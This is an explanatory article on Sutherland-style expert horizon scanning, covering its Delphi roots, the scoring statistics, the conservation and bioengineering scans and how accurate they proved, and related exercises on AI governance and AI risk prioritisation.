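# Sutherland-style horizon scanning for AI and emerging-technology risks

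## What a Sutherland-style horizon scan is and how one is run

A horizon scan is a systematic search for threats and opportunities that are emerging but still poorly known. William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at the University of Cambridge, and colleagues developed a version in which a panel of about 25 to 40 experts does the searching. Each member sends in short summaries of a few candidate developments, or issues. The panel scores them all anonymously, drops half or more, researches the rest, discusses them at a workshop and scores them again. The result is a published list of 15 or 20 issues with a paragraph or so on each. Conservation scientists have run a global scan of this kind every year since 2009. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), also at Cambridge, has used the method for biological engineering, and researchers have proposed or run related exercises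 for artificial intelligence.

The method grew out of concern about avoidable surprises. In *The need for environmental horizon scanning*, Sutherland and Woodroof (2009) argued that policymakers often decide on thin evidence because issues appear unexpectedly, although many look foreseeable afterwards. Sutherland, Bailey and colleagues had listed British examples in 2008 in *Future novel threats and opportunities facing UK biodiversity identified by horizon scanning*, including disputes over genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops and problems with biofuels, foot and mouth disease and avian influenza. Sutherland describes the biofuels case in the University of Cambridge's *the crystal ball of conservation*. Growers cut down and drained peat-rich tropical swamp forest to plant fuel crops, which arguably did more damage than burning fossil fuels, and an acrimonious argument about reversing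 the policies followed. He thinks an earlier look at the merits and problems would have avoided that argument, which may be true but can't be tested.

A Sutherland-style scan is exploratory. It looks for first signals, such as an early paper on a new technology, of issues that perhaps nobody on the panel is tracking. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, distinguish this from issue-centred scanning, which gathers further signals about an issue already on the list to confirm or deny that it is emerging. Software can do much of the issue-centred scanning, for instance by watching news feeds for reports of a particular animal disease. It helps less with exploratory scanning, because most online searches need the right keywords, and choosing them takes some idea of what one is looking for. People can also find unpublished work and conference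 talk that is not online. However, they are slow and biased, and most of the procedure below is meant to limit their biases.

### Delphi and the conservation scans

The scoring comes from the Delphi method, a way of collecting expert judgements anonymously over several rounds, with feedback between rounds. It began in the United States in the 1950s as a military forecasting tool. Mukherjee, Hugé and colleagues describe the classical form in *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation*. An organiser sends the panel a questionnaire, collates the answers, and sends each member a summary of the group's answers and a reminder of their own. The members then answer again, and the process repeats until they agree or the planned rounds run out.

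Anonymity is meant to weaken several pressures that distort ordinary meetings. People go along with the majority or the leader to keep the peace (groupthink), judge an argument by irrelevant traits of the speaker (the halo effect), and defer to members who have status or persist (dominance). They also overrate their own opinions, which anonymity can do little about, but feedback may help. Mukherjee and colleagues cite an experiment in which the share of correct answers rose from round to round when participants saw a summary of the group's answers or its written reasons, but did not rise when they answered again without this feedback.

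Sutherland's version keeps the anonymous, repeated scoring of classical Delphi but does not try to bring the panel to consensus. Scoring ends after two rounds, however much the participants still disagree. Between the rounds they argue face to face, which classical Delphi avoids.

The exercises did not use private scoring for the first few years. In one published in 2006, which chose 100 ecological questions important to British policy, policymakers voted by sticking gold and silver stars on posters in full view of one another. In *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues in science* (2011), Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues call stricter voting the major change they made as a result of experience. Participants in later exercises scored alone before the workshop. This is more rigorous but slower, since a show of hands takes about 30 seconds and collating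 scores takes tens of minutes.

Most of the present procedure was in place by the second global conservation scan, in 2010. Participants wrote briefs of about 200 words, scored each other's issues from 1 to 10, could bring back issues that had been eliminated, and scored the remaining issues again after a one-day workshop. They started with 71 issues and published 15.

### The 2017 bioengineering scan, step by step

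Wintle, Boehm and colleagues extended this procedure to a new field in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017). Their 27 participants worked in the UK or the US and came from academia, industry, innovation, security and policy. They had backgrounds in the natural and social sciences, engineering and the humanities.

Each participant asked colleagues and wider networks for ideas, then submitted two to five issues that could substantially affect global society. This consultation is the main protection against a list that reflects only who was invited, but the protection is partial. The organisers conceded that a future scan should include people from elsewhere, especially China.

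Issues must be similar in scope to be scored against each other. A very broad issue, such as "regulation of bioengineering", tends to score higher because it includes many narrower ones, but it is too familiar and vague to inform a decision. The organisers therefore circulated one topic, dual-use research, framed at five levels of granularity. Dual-use research can both benefit and harm humanity. One type is the "gain-of-function" experiment, in which scientists give an organism such as a virus new or stronger properties.

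| Level | Example | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dual-use research in general | Too broad |
| 3 | The changing regulation of gain-of-function experiments, illustrated by the US moratorium on them | About right |
| 5 | A single symposium at the US National Academies about that moratorium | Too narrow |

Levels 2 and 4 fall in between. Gain-of-function research as a whole would sit near Level 2, and *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues), the follow-up to the 2017 scan, mentions it as a topic that is still too general. The moratorium alone would be somewhere near Level 4. Participants aimed for Level 3.

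After merging duplicates, the organisers had a long list of 70 issues. They sent it to all participants without the proposers' names, so that a proposer's standing could not affect the scores. Each participant, working alone, gave every issue a suitability score from 1 to 1,000 that combined plausibility, novelty and potential impact over a period of up to about 20 years. The score is a combined judgement and not a probability, so one person can give an issue 600 because it is likely but familiar, and another because it is novel but implausible. The British scan of 2008 had used separate scales for imminence, effect and novelty. In 2020 Kemp and colleagues considered splitting the score again and also asking for estimates of uncertainty. They did neither because they thought the extra scoring would burden participants for little benefit and that experts judge their own uncertainty badly.

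Participants also ticked whether they had already heard of each issue, and the share who had is called the heard-of rate. In the experience of Wintle and colleagues, panels asked for novel issues keep drifting towards important but well-known ones, and stopping this takes both the heard-of question and a firm chair.

The organisers ranked the issues by average score, after an adjustment explained below. In response to comments from the first round, they split one issue in two and merged two pairs of similar issues. Participants could save any issue that was about to be cut. This gave specialists a way to object, since an issue that only one of them understood could get a low average score. Participants saved two issues this way and one more was added later, making a short list of 34.

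Each participant then researched three or four issues on the short list, so that every issue had two or three investigators, whom the 2020 scan called "cynics". They looked for evidence on whether the issue was plausible, novel and consequential enough to keep. Investigators never researched an issue they had submitted, and they were generally not experts in the issues they were assigned. Experts take part in the discussion anyway, and outsiders should bring fewer preconceptions, so the group has more than the enthusiast's account to go on.

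The workshop took place in Cambridge in November 2016. With the heard-of rate for each of the 34 issues in front of them, the group discussed what was new about each issue and what challenges and opportunities it presented. Related scans have also required the person who proposed an issue to stay silent until others had spoken, two in the 2010 conservation scan and three in the 2020 bioengineering scan. This rule stops the proposer from setting the terms of the discussion and helps hide who the proposer is.

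After the discussion, the participants confidentially scored the issues again. The organisers then showed them the 20 highest-scoring issues and let them make final corrections. One issue turned out to be an example of another, so the group merged the two and added the issue in 21st place. The participants also voted to replace "brain–machine interfaces", which they thought fell outside biological engineering, with an issue that had scored slightly lower. Because the top 20 had similar scores, Wintle and colleagues did not rank them but grouped them by when each would be most relevant (within five years, in five to ten, or later).

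In the 2020 scan, 11 of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 after the first round. Kemp and colleagues interpret this as a sign that deliberation at the workshop shifted participants' views. It probably did, but 13 of the 38 participants could not attend, so some of the movement may have come from having a smaller and somewhat different panel for the second round of scoring.

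The organisers left out the extreme risk posed by small malicious groups with growing access to resources because it was already widely discussed, and adaptive governance because it was too broad. They said explicitly that the resulting list is not a list of the most important issues in the field, so it would be a mistake to read a horizon scan as a ranking of dangers.

### From scores to a ranking

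People use a scale of 1 to 1,000 in different ways. Some spread their marks over the whole range and others keep within a narrow band, and in a plain average the first group has far more influence. The bioengineering scans therefore converted each mark into a z-score, which restates it as a distance from that participant's own average:

z = (score − participant's mean) / participant's standard deviation

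The standard deviation measures how widely the participant's marks are spread. An invented example with three participants and three issues shows the effect.

| | Issue P | Issue Q | Issue R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 900 | 100 | 500 |
| Participant B | 500 | 560 | 530 |
| Participant C | 600 | 640 | 620 |
| Mean of raw scores | 667 | 433 | 550 |
| Mean z-score | −0.41 | +0.41 | 0 |
| Median rank | 3 | 1 | 2 |

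On raw scores P wins easily, although two of the three participants put it last. A alone decides the result. Now take the z-scores. A's marks have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 327, so P gets (900 − 500) / 327 = +1.22 from A, and Q gets −1.22. B's mean is 530 and B's standard deviation only about 24.5, so P gets (500 − 530) / 24.5 = −1.22 and Q gets +1.22. C's marks come out the same as B's. The averages are then −0.41 for P and +0.41 for Q, and Q comes first. (This uses the population standard deviation. The sample version gives −0.33 and +0.33 and the same order.)

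After the correction, B's 60-point gap between P and Q counts exactly as much as A's 800-point gap. This is fair if A simply spreads scores more widely. But if A knows that P matters enormously and B is close to indifferent, the z-score discards a real difference between their judgments, and there is no way to tell from the scores alone which case applies.

Converting scores to z-scores also doesn't fully protect against lopsided marking. A participant who gave one issue 1,000 and the other 69 the same low mark would give the first issue a z-score of about 8.3. Averaged over 27 participants, that adds roughly 0.3 to the issue's mean z-score. There is no sign that anyone did this. The 2020 rule that no participant may give two issues the same score would hardly reduce the effect.

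Averages also hide disagreement. To measure it, Wintle and colleagues computed Kendall's W on the first-round scores. W runs from 0 to 1, and it is 1 when all participants rank the issues in the same order. For m participants and n issues without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S comes from adding up the ranks that each issue received, subtracting the average total from each total, squaring the differences and summing them. In the example P's ranks are 1, 3 and 3, which add up to 7. Q's add up to 5 and R's to 6. The average total is 6, so S = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and W = 24 / 216 = 0.11. That is low, as it should be with one participant ranking the issues in the reverse order of the other two.

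For the 2017 scan, W was 0.150. The organisers called this agreement "substantial", which overstates it. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁵, but this means only that the agreement was very unlikely to be due to chance, not that it was strong. The organisers also compared pairs of participants using Spearman's rho, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. The median over 210 pairs was 0.112 and the highest value was 0.463. Since 21 people form 210 pairs, the analysis apparently covers 21 of the 27 participants. Forty-eight of the correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about ten. The participants therefore shared some opinions but differed a great deal. This is not a defect in a panel chosen for variety, but another 27 people might well have sent a different set of 34 issues to the workshop.

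### How the conservation scan now does it

The annual conservation scan has kept the same basic structure but varied the details. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe the seventeenth scan in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. Its 26 participants consulted an estimated 700 people and submitted 96 issues. The organisers excluded six issues about the current upheaval in geopolitical funding as out of scope and merged two pairs, which left 88 to score.

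Each participant was randomly assigned one of three lists that presented the 88 summaries in different orders, so that the same issues were not always scored by tired readers. Participants scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 on novelty and potential impact over the next five to ten years, and the organisers converted each person's scores into ranks from 1 to 88.

The scan also treated an issue as too well known, and liable to removal, if more than 55% of participants had heard of it. Three issues exceeded that threshold. Participants could still argue for keeping a well-known or low-ranked issue if they thought it significant enough, and they kept one. After another merger and the replacement of two issues, one because it raised ethical concerns and the other because an earlier scan had covered it, 35 issues went forward.

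The 2017 bioengineering scan had no such threshold and used the heard-of rate only to inform the discussion. In the 2020 bioengineering scan, the median heard-of rate among the final 20 issues was about 68%, so at least half of that list would have been open to challenge under the conservation rule. The comparison is a little unfair, because bioengineering specialists will have heard of most things in their field, and the 2017 scan was meant to find issues little known outside it. A heard-of rate measures how new an issue is to the panel, and neither scan measured how new the issues were to the people who would read the list.

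Each participant in the 2026 scan researched four or five issues, none of them their own. At the workshop in September 2025, 23 people met in person and three joined online, and the group scored each issue right after discussing it. The organisers again turned the scores into ranks and published the 15 issues with the best median rank, the middle value when all the participants' ranks for an issue are put in order. One extreme mark barely moves a median, so the lopsided marking described above would have almost no effect here. In the invented example, the median ranks give the same order as the z-scores, with Q first and P last. However, ranks discard even more information than z-scores because they keep only the order in which a participant placed the issues, not the distances between them. An issue therefore gets no extra credit when a few people consider it far more important than all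 the others.

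## What the scans found and how well they anticipated events

CSER's two bioengineering scans, published in 2017 and 2020, listed 20 issues each. Several of those issues have since become important, and some arrived much sooner than the panels expected.

The 2017 list included platform technologies for emerging pandemics, which are reusable systems that developers can adapt quickly to a new pathogen. Wintle and colleagues put this issue in the group most relevant more than ten years ahead. COVID-19 appeared three years after their workshop, and by the end of December 2020 the UK and the US had authorised vaccines based on messenger RNA, a platform of this kind. The panel therefore picked the right issue but badly misjudged the timing. Its examples were standard backbones for influenza vaccines and antibodies grown in plants, and it did not mention messenger RNA. It did better on distribution,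 warning that political and economic barriers could keep such products from people who needed them. Rich countries did buy most of the early doses.

Human genome editing was on the same list, in the group for the next five years. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. (Kemp and colleagues mistakenly date the announcement to late 2019.) The timing was right this time, but the possibility was already known in 2016. Wintle and colleagues cite experiments on human embryos published in 2015.

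The 2020 list included cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and robots run the experiments. Kemp and colleagues worried that the operators may never ask what an experiment is for, and that few biosecurity guidelines covered this. The 2017 panel had already discussed cloud labs, but as a target for hackers who might tamper with DNA sequences. In 2021, Carnegie Mellon University announced that it would build a cloud lab for its researchers. In 2023, a team there reported a system based on the language model GPT-4 that could write working instructions for a commercial cloud lab, so both people and software can now use these services.

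Protein design with machine learning is probably the best prediction on either list. The 2020 panel expected that within five years, better predictions of protein structure would make it much easier to design proteins for a chosen function. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a large advance in structure prediction later that year, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for work on protein design and structure prediction. The panel also warned that the same methods could produce more lethal agents or make toxins easier to manufacture. However, the first AlphaFold had won the main structure-prediction contest in 2018, so signs of this progress were visible about a year before the panel met.

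The panels misjudged timing in both directions. The 2020 panel expected replacement organs from pigs to be more than ten years away, but surgeons transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient in January 2022. He died two months later, and routine use may still take as long as the panel expected. The 2017 panel expected artificial photosynthesis for making fuel within five years, but it is still mostly laboratory research.

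Anyone who already knows what happened can easily find accurate predictions in a list of 40 issues. The issues are also hard to prove wrong, because a summary headed "human genome editing" gives no criteria for failure. A reviewer of the 2020 paper asked which of the 2017 issues had come into effect. Kemp and colleagues replied that a full analysis would need its own method and article, and instead described progress on four of the 20. No one seems to have published the full analysis since.

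### What the 2020 scan shows about the procedure

The first round of scoring in the 2020 scan cut 83 issues to 41. Of the 38 participants, 25 attended the workshop to choose the final 20, 11 of which had ranked outside the top 20 after the first round.

That number looks less impressive next to what chance would produce. Of the 41 issues on the short list, 21 were outside the first-round top 20. If someone had drawn the final 20 out of a hat, the expected number from outside would have been

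20 × 21/41 ≈ 10.2

The observed figure was 11. Four of the final top five also came from outside, and a random draw would produce four or more from outside about 19% of the time. So issues ranked high in the first round had no visible advantage in the second.

This reordering fits Kemp and colleagues' explanation that the discussion changed people's minds. It also fits the explanation that the scores are mostly noise, in which case any second round would have reshuffled the list, especially with a smaller panel. The reordering therefore can't show that the second list was better than the first. A useful check would be to have part of the panel rescore the issues without discussion. An easier check is to split the first-round panel in half at random and see how far the two halves agree on a top 20, which is already possible because Kemp and colleagues put the anonymised score sheets online.

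The organisers also tested the use of devil's advocates to make the panel less likely to miss improbable events with large effects. They secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative and transformative issues, and asked two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Kemp and colleagues found that the first pair were "disproportionately successful", since four of their issues reached the final list, compared with about one for an average pair. But that pair had submitted nine issues, far more than average, so the fairer comparison is per issue.

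| Stage | Devil's advocates' issues | All issues | Chance of doing at least as well at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long list to short list | 6 of 9 (67%) | 41 of 83 (49%) | 23% |
| Short list to final list | 4 of 6 (67%) | 20 of 41 (49%) | 31% |
| Long list to final list | 4 of 9 (44%) | 20 of 83 (24%) | 14% |

A result this good would occur by chance about one time in seven, so the experiment only weakly suggests that the role helps. Even a stronger result could have meant only that these two people were good at writing issues. Their proposals were hardly more novel than the rest. On average, 68% of participants had heard of them, against 70% for the short list as a whole. Kemp and colleagues lower the figure to 61% by leaving out the two best-known issues, but almost any group of issues looks more novel without its best-known ones. They published no measure of what the second pair achieved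 at the workshop. To their credit, they reported all these figures when the reviewers asked for them.

The panel's makeup also shaped the results. Half of the participants were new, and the panel now came from six continents instead of two countries. Most members still came from rich countries, and few came from industry, policy or affected communities. The participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia all missed the workshop. Kemp and colleagues attribute the large differences between the two final lists to the new participants, a broader definition of bioengineering and real changes in the field. The participants' expertise didn't directly determine the results, though. Medical issues dominated the 2017 list even though more of the participants worked on food, agriculture and the environment.

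The 2017 organisers gave the engineering of neural cells to connect better with computers as an example of something too improbable, difficult or distant to include, though Wintle and colleagues conceded that year that such far-off ideas can make good horizon-scanning issues. The idea returned three years later, when "neuronal probes", electronic devices that fuse with living neurons, made the final list. The supporting research had all appeared in the meantime.

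### The ten-year review

The conservation scans have a longer record, and their organisers have checked part of it. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) revisited all 15 topics from the first global scan, held in 2009. They wrote a short review of each topic, counted the scientific and news articles that mentioned it before and after the scan, and scored its change in importance with a Delphi-style procedure.

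| Outcome after ten years | Topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The top group included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones and similar devices to collect environmental data. Changes in denitrifying bacteria were among the topics that did not grow in importance.

This is a respectable result for a search that deliberately looks for uncertain issues, but later publications have made it sound better than it was. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, wrote that "almost all" the issues had increased in importance, which is generous given that three of the 15 had not emerged. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* repeats the figures for the five major topics and the six moderate ones but leaves out the other four.

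The best evidence that the topics were new to their intended readers is a 2010 survey in which the organisers asked 12 global conservation organisations about them. Wintle and colleagues' 2024 chapter reports that 77% had not heard of microplastics, 54% had not heard of synthetic meat and 31% had not heard of mobile sensing. (These percentages fit 10, 7 and 4 out of 13 answers, not 12.) Awareness had risen when the organisers repeated the survey in 2018. Marine scientists had been writing about microplastics since at least 2004, but the panel noticed the problem when most of the large conservation bodies had missed it, which is arguably more useful than discovering it.

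The review has three weaknesses as a test of the method. The first is that eight of its nine authors had also co-written the original scan, *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, 2010), so most of the reviewers were assessing their own work. The article counts give some protection against leniency, but the reviewers still had to decide whether an effect was "moderate".

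A more serious problem is that nobody checked what happened to the issues the panel had rejected. The number of papers on almost any scientific topic grows over ten years. If 11 of 15 rejected issues had also turned out to have moderate or widespread effects, the scoring and the workshop would have added nothing. The 2020 bioengineering scan would allow a proper comparison, because the scores for all 83 of its issues are public. Independent judges could rate how each issue has developed without knowing which ones made the final list.

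The review also didn't count misses, the important developments that the scan never listed. Wintle and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their 2024 chapter. Without a count of misses, one can estimate how many of the listed issues became important, but not what share of all important developments the scan caught. That share matters more to anyone who uses a scan to avoid surprises.

### Artificial superintelligence in the 2016 scan

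*A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2016* (Sutherland, Broad and colleagues, 2015) listed artificial superintelligence alongside electric pulse trawling, artificial islands and testosterone in water. The term usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. The topic came through the scan's usual process, in which the 24 panel members, who included journalists and professional horizon scanners, searched for issues themselves and consulted more than 400 other people, according to Ensia (2015). WILDLABS (2016) counted superintelligence among the nine potential threats on the list. The idea was already familiar elsewhere, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a well-known book about it in 2014, but asking what it might mean for conservation was new.

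In a retrospective in the 2026 scan, Sutherland and colleagues reported that the issue had "undergone a rapid development". AI has advanced extremely fast since 2016, and the panel deserves credit for raising it with an audience that was paying little attention. But the evidence in the retrospective concerns more ordinary tools: software that identifies species, processes images and sound recordings, and makes maps. Sutherland and colleagues also warn that funding may shift to large organisations that can work remotely, at the expense of local knowledge and field skills. Those concerns are reasonable, but they don't depend on superintelligence. The panel was right that AI would matter to conservation, but Sutherland and colleagues treat this as if it confirmed the more specific issue of superintelligence.

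It also covers only six of the 15 issues from 2016 and describes developments in all six, so a reader can't work out a success rate from these chosen cases. The omissions include at least one apparent success, which is some evidence against cherry-picking. According to *A horizon scan of emerging issues for global conservation in 2019*, the European Parliament voted in January 2018 to ban electric pulse trawling, although the practice at first continued much as before.

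One of the six is also hard to judge because governments acted to prevent the threat. The 2016 panel warned that melting ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing, and an international agreement that took effect in 2021 ruled this out for at least 16 years. It would be odd to count the warning as a false alarm, but there is also little basis for crediting the scan with the agreement. Sutherland and colleagues say that there is no way to determine whether a scan affected what happened to an issue.

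### Opinion or prediction?

In his 1975 book *Delphi Critique*, Harold Sackman objected that the Delphi method confuses opinion with systematic prediction. According to Wintle and colleagues in the 2017 scan, he thought the method produced false precision and too much confidence in the results. The objection applies to these scans too, because their procedure can make an average of guesses, reported to three decimal places, look like a measurement.

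Wintle and colleagues accept part of this, saying that trend analysis will probably do better when the event is precisely defined and past data exist. A scan deals with questions that lack such data, where the realistic alternative is an ordinary meeting. Delphi groups have produced better forecasts and judgements than ordinary meetings, and Wintle and colleagues believe that this advantage carries over to broader questions about the future. This is plausible, since anonymity should help in the same way whatever the subject, but it remains an assumption. Their decision not to rank the final 20 issues is a fairly good response to the charge of false precision.

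In 2020 Kemp and colleagues cited a review by Parente and Anderson-Parente of a long-term Delphi exercise on the health sector, in which the results were accurate for 14 of 18 issues (78%). This rate is hard to interpret without information on how difficult the forecasts were, because a panel that forecasts what it considers likely can score well by choosing safe developments. Participants in a horizon scan discard familiar issues and deliberately keep some doubtful ones, so they should expect a lower rate. If every issue came true, they were probably too cautious. The health result shows that a Delphi panel can forecast well over a long period, but it is weak evidence that a panel can find the right obscure issues.

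The organisers now put less weight on accuracy. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) reports that they value scanning more for helping people prepare than for predicting events, so by that standard a scan succeeds if it leads someone to prepare.

### Who has used the results

The clearest case of a scan being used comes from Antarctic research. Scientists submitted about 1,000 research questions, and 75 representatives, chosen by nomination and voting, reduced them to 80 at a workshop. A second project then surveyed the community about the technology the research would need, its cost and its development time, and brought 60 experts together to discuss access, logistics and international cooperation. Wintle and colleagues write in their 2024 chapter that national Antarctic programmes have used the results to set goals, judge past investments and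 guide new ones. The second project probably led to much of this use, because it included the people who fund and organise the fieldwork and gave them a road map with costs rather than just a list of issues.

The annual conservation scans have had a more modest role. The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) has used them in its strategic planning, though it also had a stake in them because it helped pay for them. The sums are small. Sutherland and Ockendon put the total budget at £9,000 a year and NERC's contribution over a decade at about £60,000. At that price, a scan is worth the money if it influences one moderately important decision.

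CSER researchers have also adapted the method to set research priorities. For *80 Questions for UK Biological Security* (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021), 41 experts from universities, industry and government consulted 168 others and proposed 450 questions. The experts voted on these, and 35 participants cut and refined them to 80 at a one-day workshop. The questions cover disease threats, invasive species, bioengineering, misuse, governance, and communication and behaviour. The organisers hoped that the list would direct research funding and help the government carry out its 2018 Biological Security Strategy. Researchers tend to check late, if at all, whether funders followed such a list. A similar list of 100 questions for global conservation came out in 2008, and almost a decade passed without a published study of progress on the questions, according to *Ten-year assessment of the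 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* (2018).

Sometimes a policy follows a scan, but it is unclear whether the scan influenced it. Sutherland, Clout and colleagues give two examples in *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2015*. They had raised the environmental effects of nanosilver in 2010, and a European Commission scientific committee published an opinion on it in 2014. They had discussed the greenhouse gas nitrogen trifluoride in the 2011 scan, and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard for reporting emissions, added it to its list in 2013. They admit that their scans probably coincided with growing awareness of such topics rather than causing it, because an emerging trend tends to show up in many places at once. A year earlier, *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* had claimed less cautiously that the exercise "has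 been influential in the past".

A scan's influence is easier to trace when the organisation making the decision uses the scan itself. Since 2006, the Australian government has used an online system, the International Biosecurity Intelligence System, to watch for animal and plant diseases. Wintle and colleagues (2024) describe how the system picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further searches showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia began to decontaminate all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

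## Applying the method to AI governance

AI governance has no record comparable to that of the conservation scans, although researchers planned to bring horizon scanning to AI a decade ago. From 2016 to 2019, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge had a project to map possible AI breakthroughs and their social consequences. The centre thought it could apply standard horizon-scanning methods immediately. It also wanted to find the questions on which people disagreed most, try to resolve them with the help of AI sceptics, and bring together an unusually wide group, including historians, ecologists, economists, lawyers and people from industry. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who was also director of research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, led the project, according to the centre's profile.

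Looking for disagreement would have been a useful change. In an ordinary scan, an issue that half the panel scores very high and the other half very low ranks in the middle and probably drops out, even though more research might settle a real dispute. But the centre's page on the project lists no publications, and a search found no report or list of issues. The centre said the work would inform its research on value alignment and on trust and transparency, so it may have used the results only internally.

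### The closest thing to a full scan

Three searches for a full Sutherland-style scan of AI governance also found none, though a government or company may have run one without publishing it. The searches did find a full scan in a neighbouring field, *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues* by Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025), which covers the military use of AI to enhance human performance, for instance through implants that connect a soldier's brain to a computer.

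The 33 participants came from eight countries and produced a long list of 62 issues. The scoring, the question about whether participants had heard of each issue, and the use of "cynics" were much the same as in the 2020 bioengineering scan. Twenty of the participants met in Boston for two days in June 2022. The final 12 issues include brain implants that an enemy could hack, pressure on soldiers to accept enhancements, and the question of whether people who work with AI know how to respond to a "59% chance of attack".

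The published account is inconsistent about the short list. The introduction gives 20 issues, but according to the methods section the organisers took only the top 12 to the workshop. If 12 is right, the first-round scores almost entirely determined the outcome. The group also seems to have agreed on the final list before its members scored the issues again. In the bioengineering scans, the second private score selects the final issues, whereas here it could only rank them, and Hereth and colleagues didn't publish a ranking.

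Participants arrived assuming that AI would only advise human decision-makers, but the discussion led some to drop this assumption for uses such as logistics. 79% of the panel came from the humanities and social sciences, which suits a scan about ethics but would be a poor mix for judging whether a technical development is plausible.

APPI's *Horizon scanning for emerging risks and opportunities* describes a Delphi-based project for the New South Wales Cabinet Office that involved more than 30 academic experts. Its three themes were AI, economics and health.

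### Exercises that use part of the method

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to find early warning signs, or "canaries", of major AI developments. Experts first name milestones on the way to a chosen event, such as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Organisers ask experts about their own fields. They might ask machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day and psychologists about human abilities that machines lack, then turn each limit into a milestone. Next, the experts draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. The canaries are the milestones with arrows to many others. In a hypothetical case where better long-term memory would unlock planning, office work and scientific research, while better speech recognition would unlock only telephone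 support, memory would be the canary.

This approach keeps the varied panel and the group discussion but has no anonymous scoring or test for novelty. It also starts with an event already in mind, so it is closer to what Wintle and colleagues call issue-centred scanning. Its advantage is that it gives a regulator something specific to monitor. Its weakness is that it assumes experts can foresee the order in which capabilities will arrive. Cremer and Whittlestone defend this assumption with examples from human evolution and engineering, but a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, about 15 years before computers became good at recognising everyday objects in photographs. Cremer and Whittlestone describe the method as a prototype and illustrate it without testing it.

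Sutherland's own group has applied most of the procedure to AI, but to find useful applications. For *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, Reynolds, Beery and colleagues brought together 18 conservation scientists and nine computer scientists and AI specialists in 2024. The panel proposed 104 ideas, discussed 28 of them for ten minutes each and chose 21, including tools for monitoring the wildlife trade. Participants scored the ideas on potential impact and likelihood of success, not on novelty. Leaving out novelty is reasonable when choosing projects, but a panel that scored AI threats this way would mostly pick familiar ones.

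Reynolds and colleagues also had to handle online participants who could attend only some of the sessions, as any worldwide AI panel would. If a participant scored s of N ideas, the organisers multiplied each of that person's ranks by N/(s + 1). For someone who scored 10 of the 28 ideas, the factor is 28/11, or about 2.5, so ranks 1 to 10 spread out to roughly 2.5 to 25.5. This is almost exactly right if the ten ideas are a random sample of the 28. But the organisers had arranged the sessions by theme, so if someone attended only the session on images and remote sensing, the adjustment would have placed the best of those ideas near the top of that person's whole list, even if all of them were weak.

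The closest exercise by subject is a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method designed to map disagreements about policy. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes one on European AI governance, run in mid-2024. Of the 203 experts invited, 22 answered the first questionnaire, 19 answered the second and 12 answered both. The respondents agreed that keeping EU rules up to date would depend more on enforcement than on technical details. They also thought that some of the policies they liked best, such as greater citizen participation, were less likely to happen. This gap between what experts want and what they expect may be the most useful result for a policymaker, and a Sutherland-style scan would miss it because it doesn't ask about desirability. However, the organisers wrote the questions, reported the first-round results only in general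 terms and asked different questions in the second round. Respondents therefore could not revise a judgement after seeing what others thought, which is the step that distinguishes a Delphi from a survey.

### Ranking a fixed list of risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger exercise, in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The repository's compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into categories. For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. The experts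 did this once assuming no new AI safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between them, participants received the usual Delphi feedback, including one another's written reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. These are the five risks that they judged most severe:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards (95% interval) | With pragmatic safeguards |
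|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With them, five still did: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

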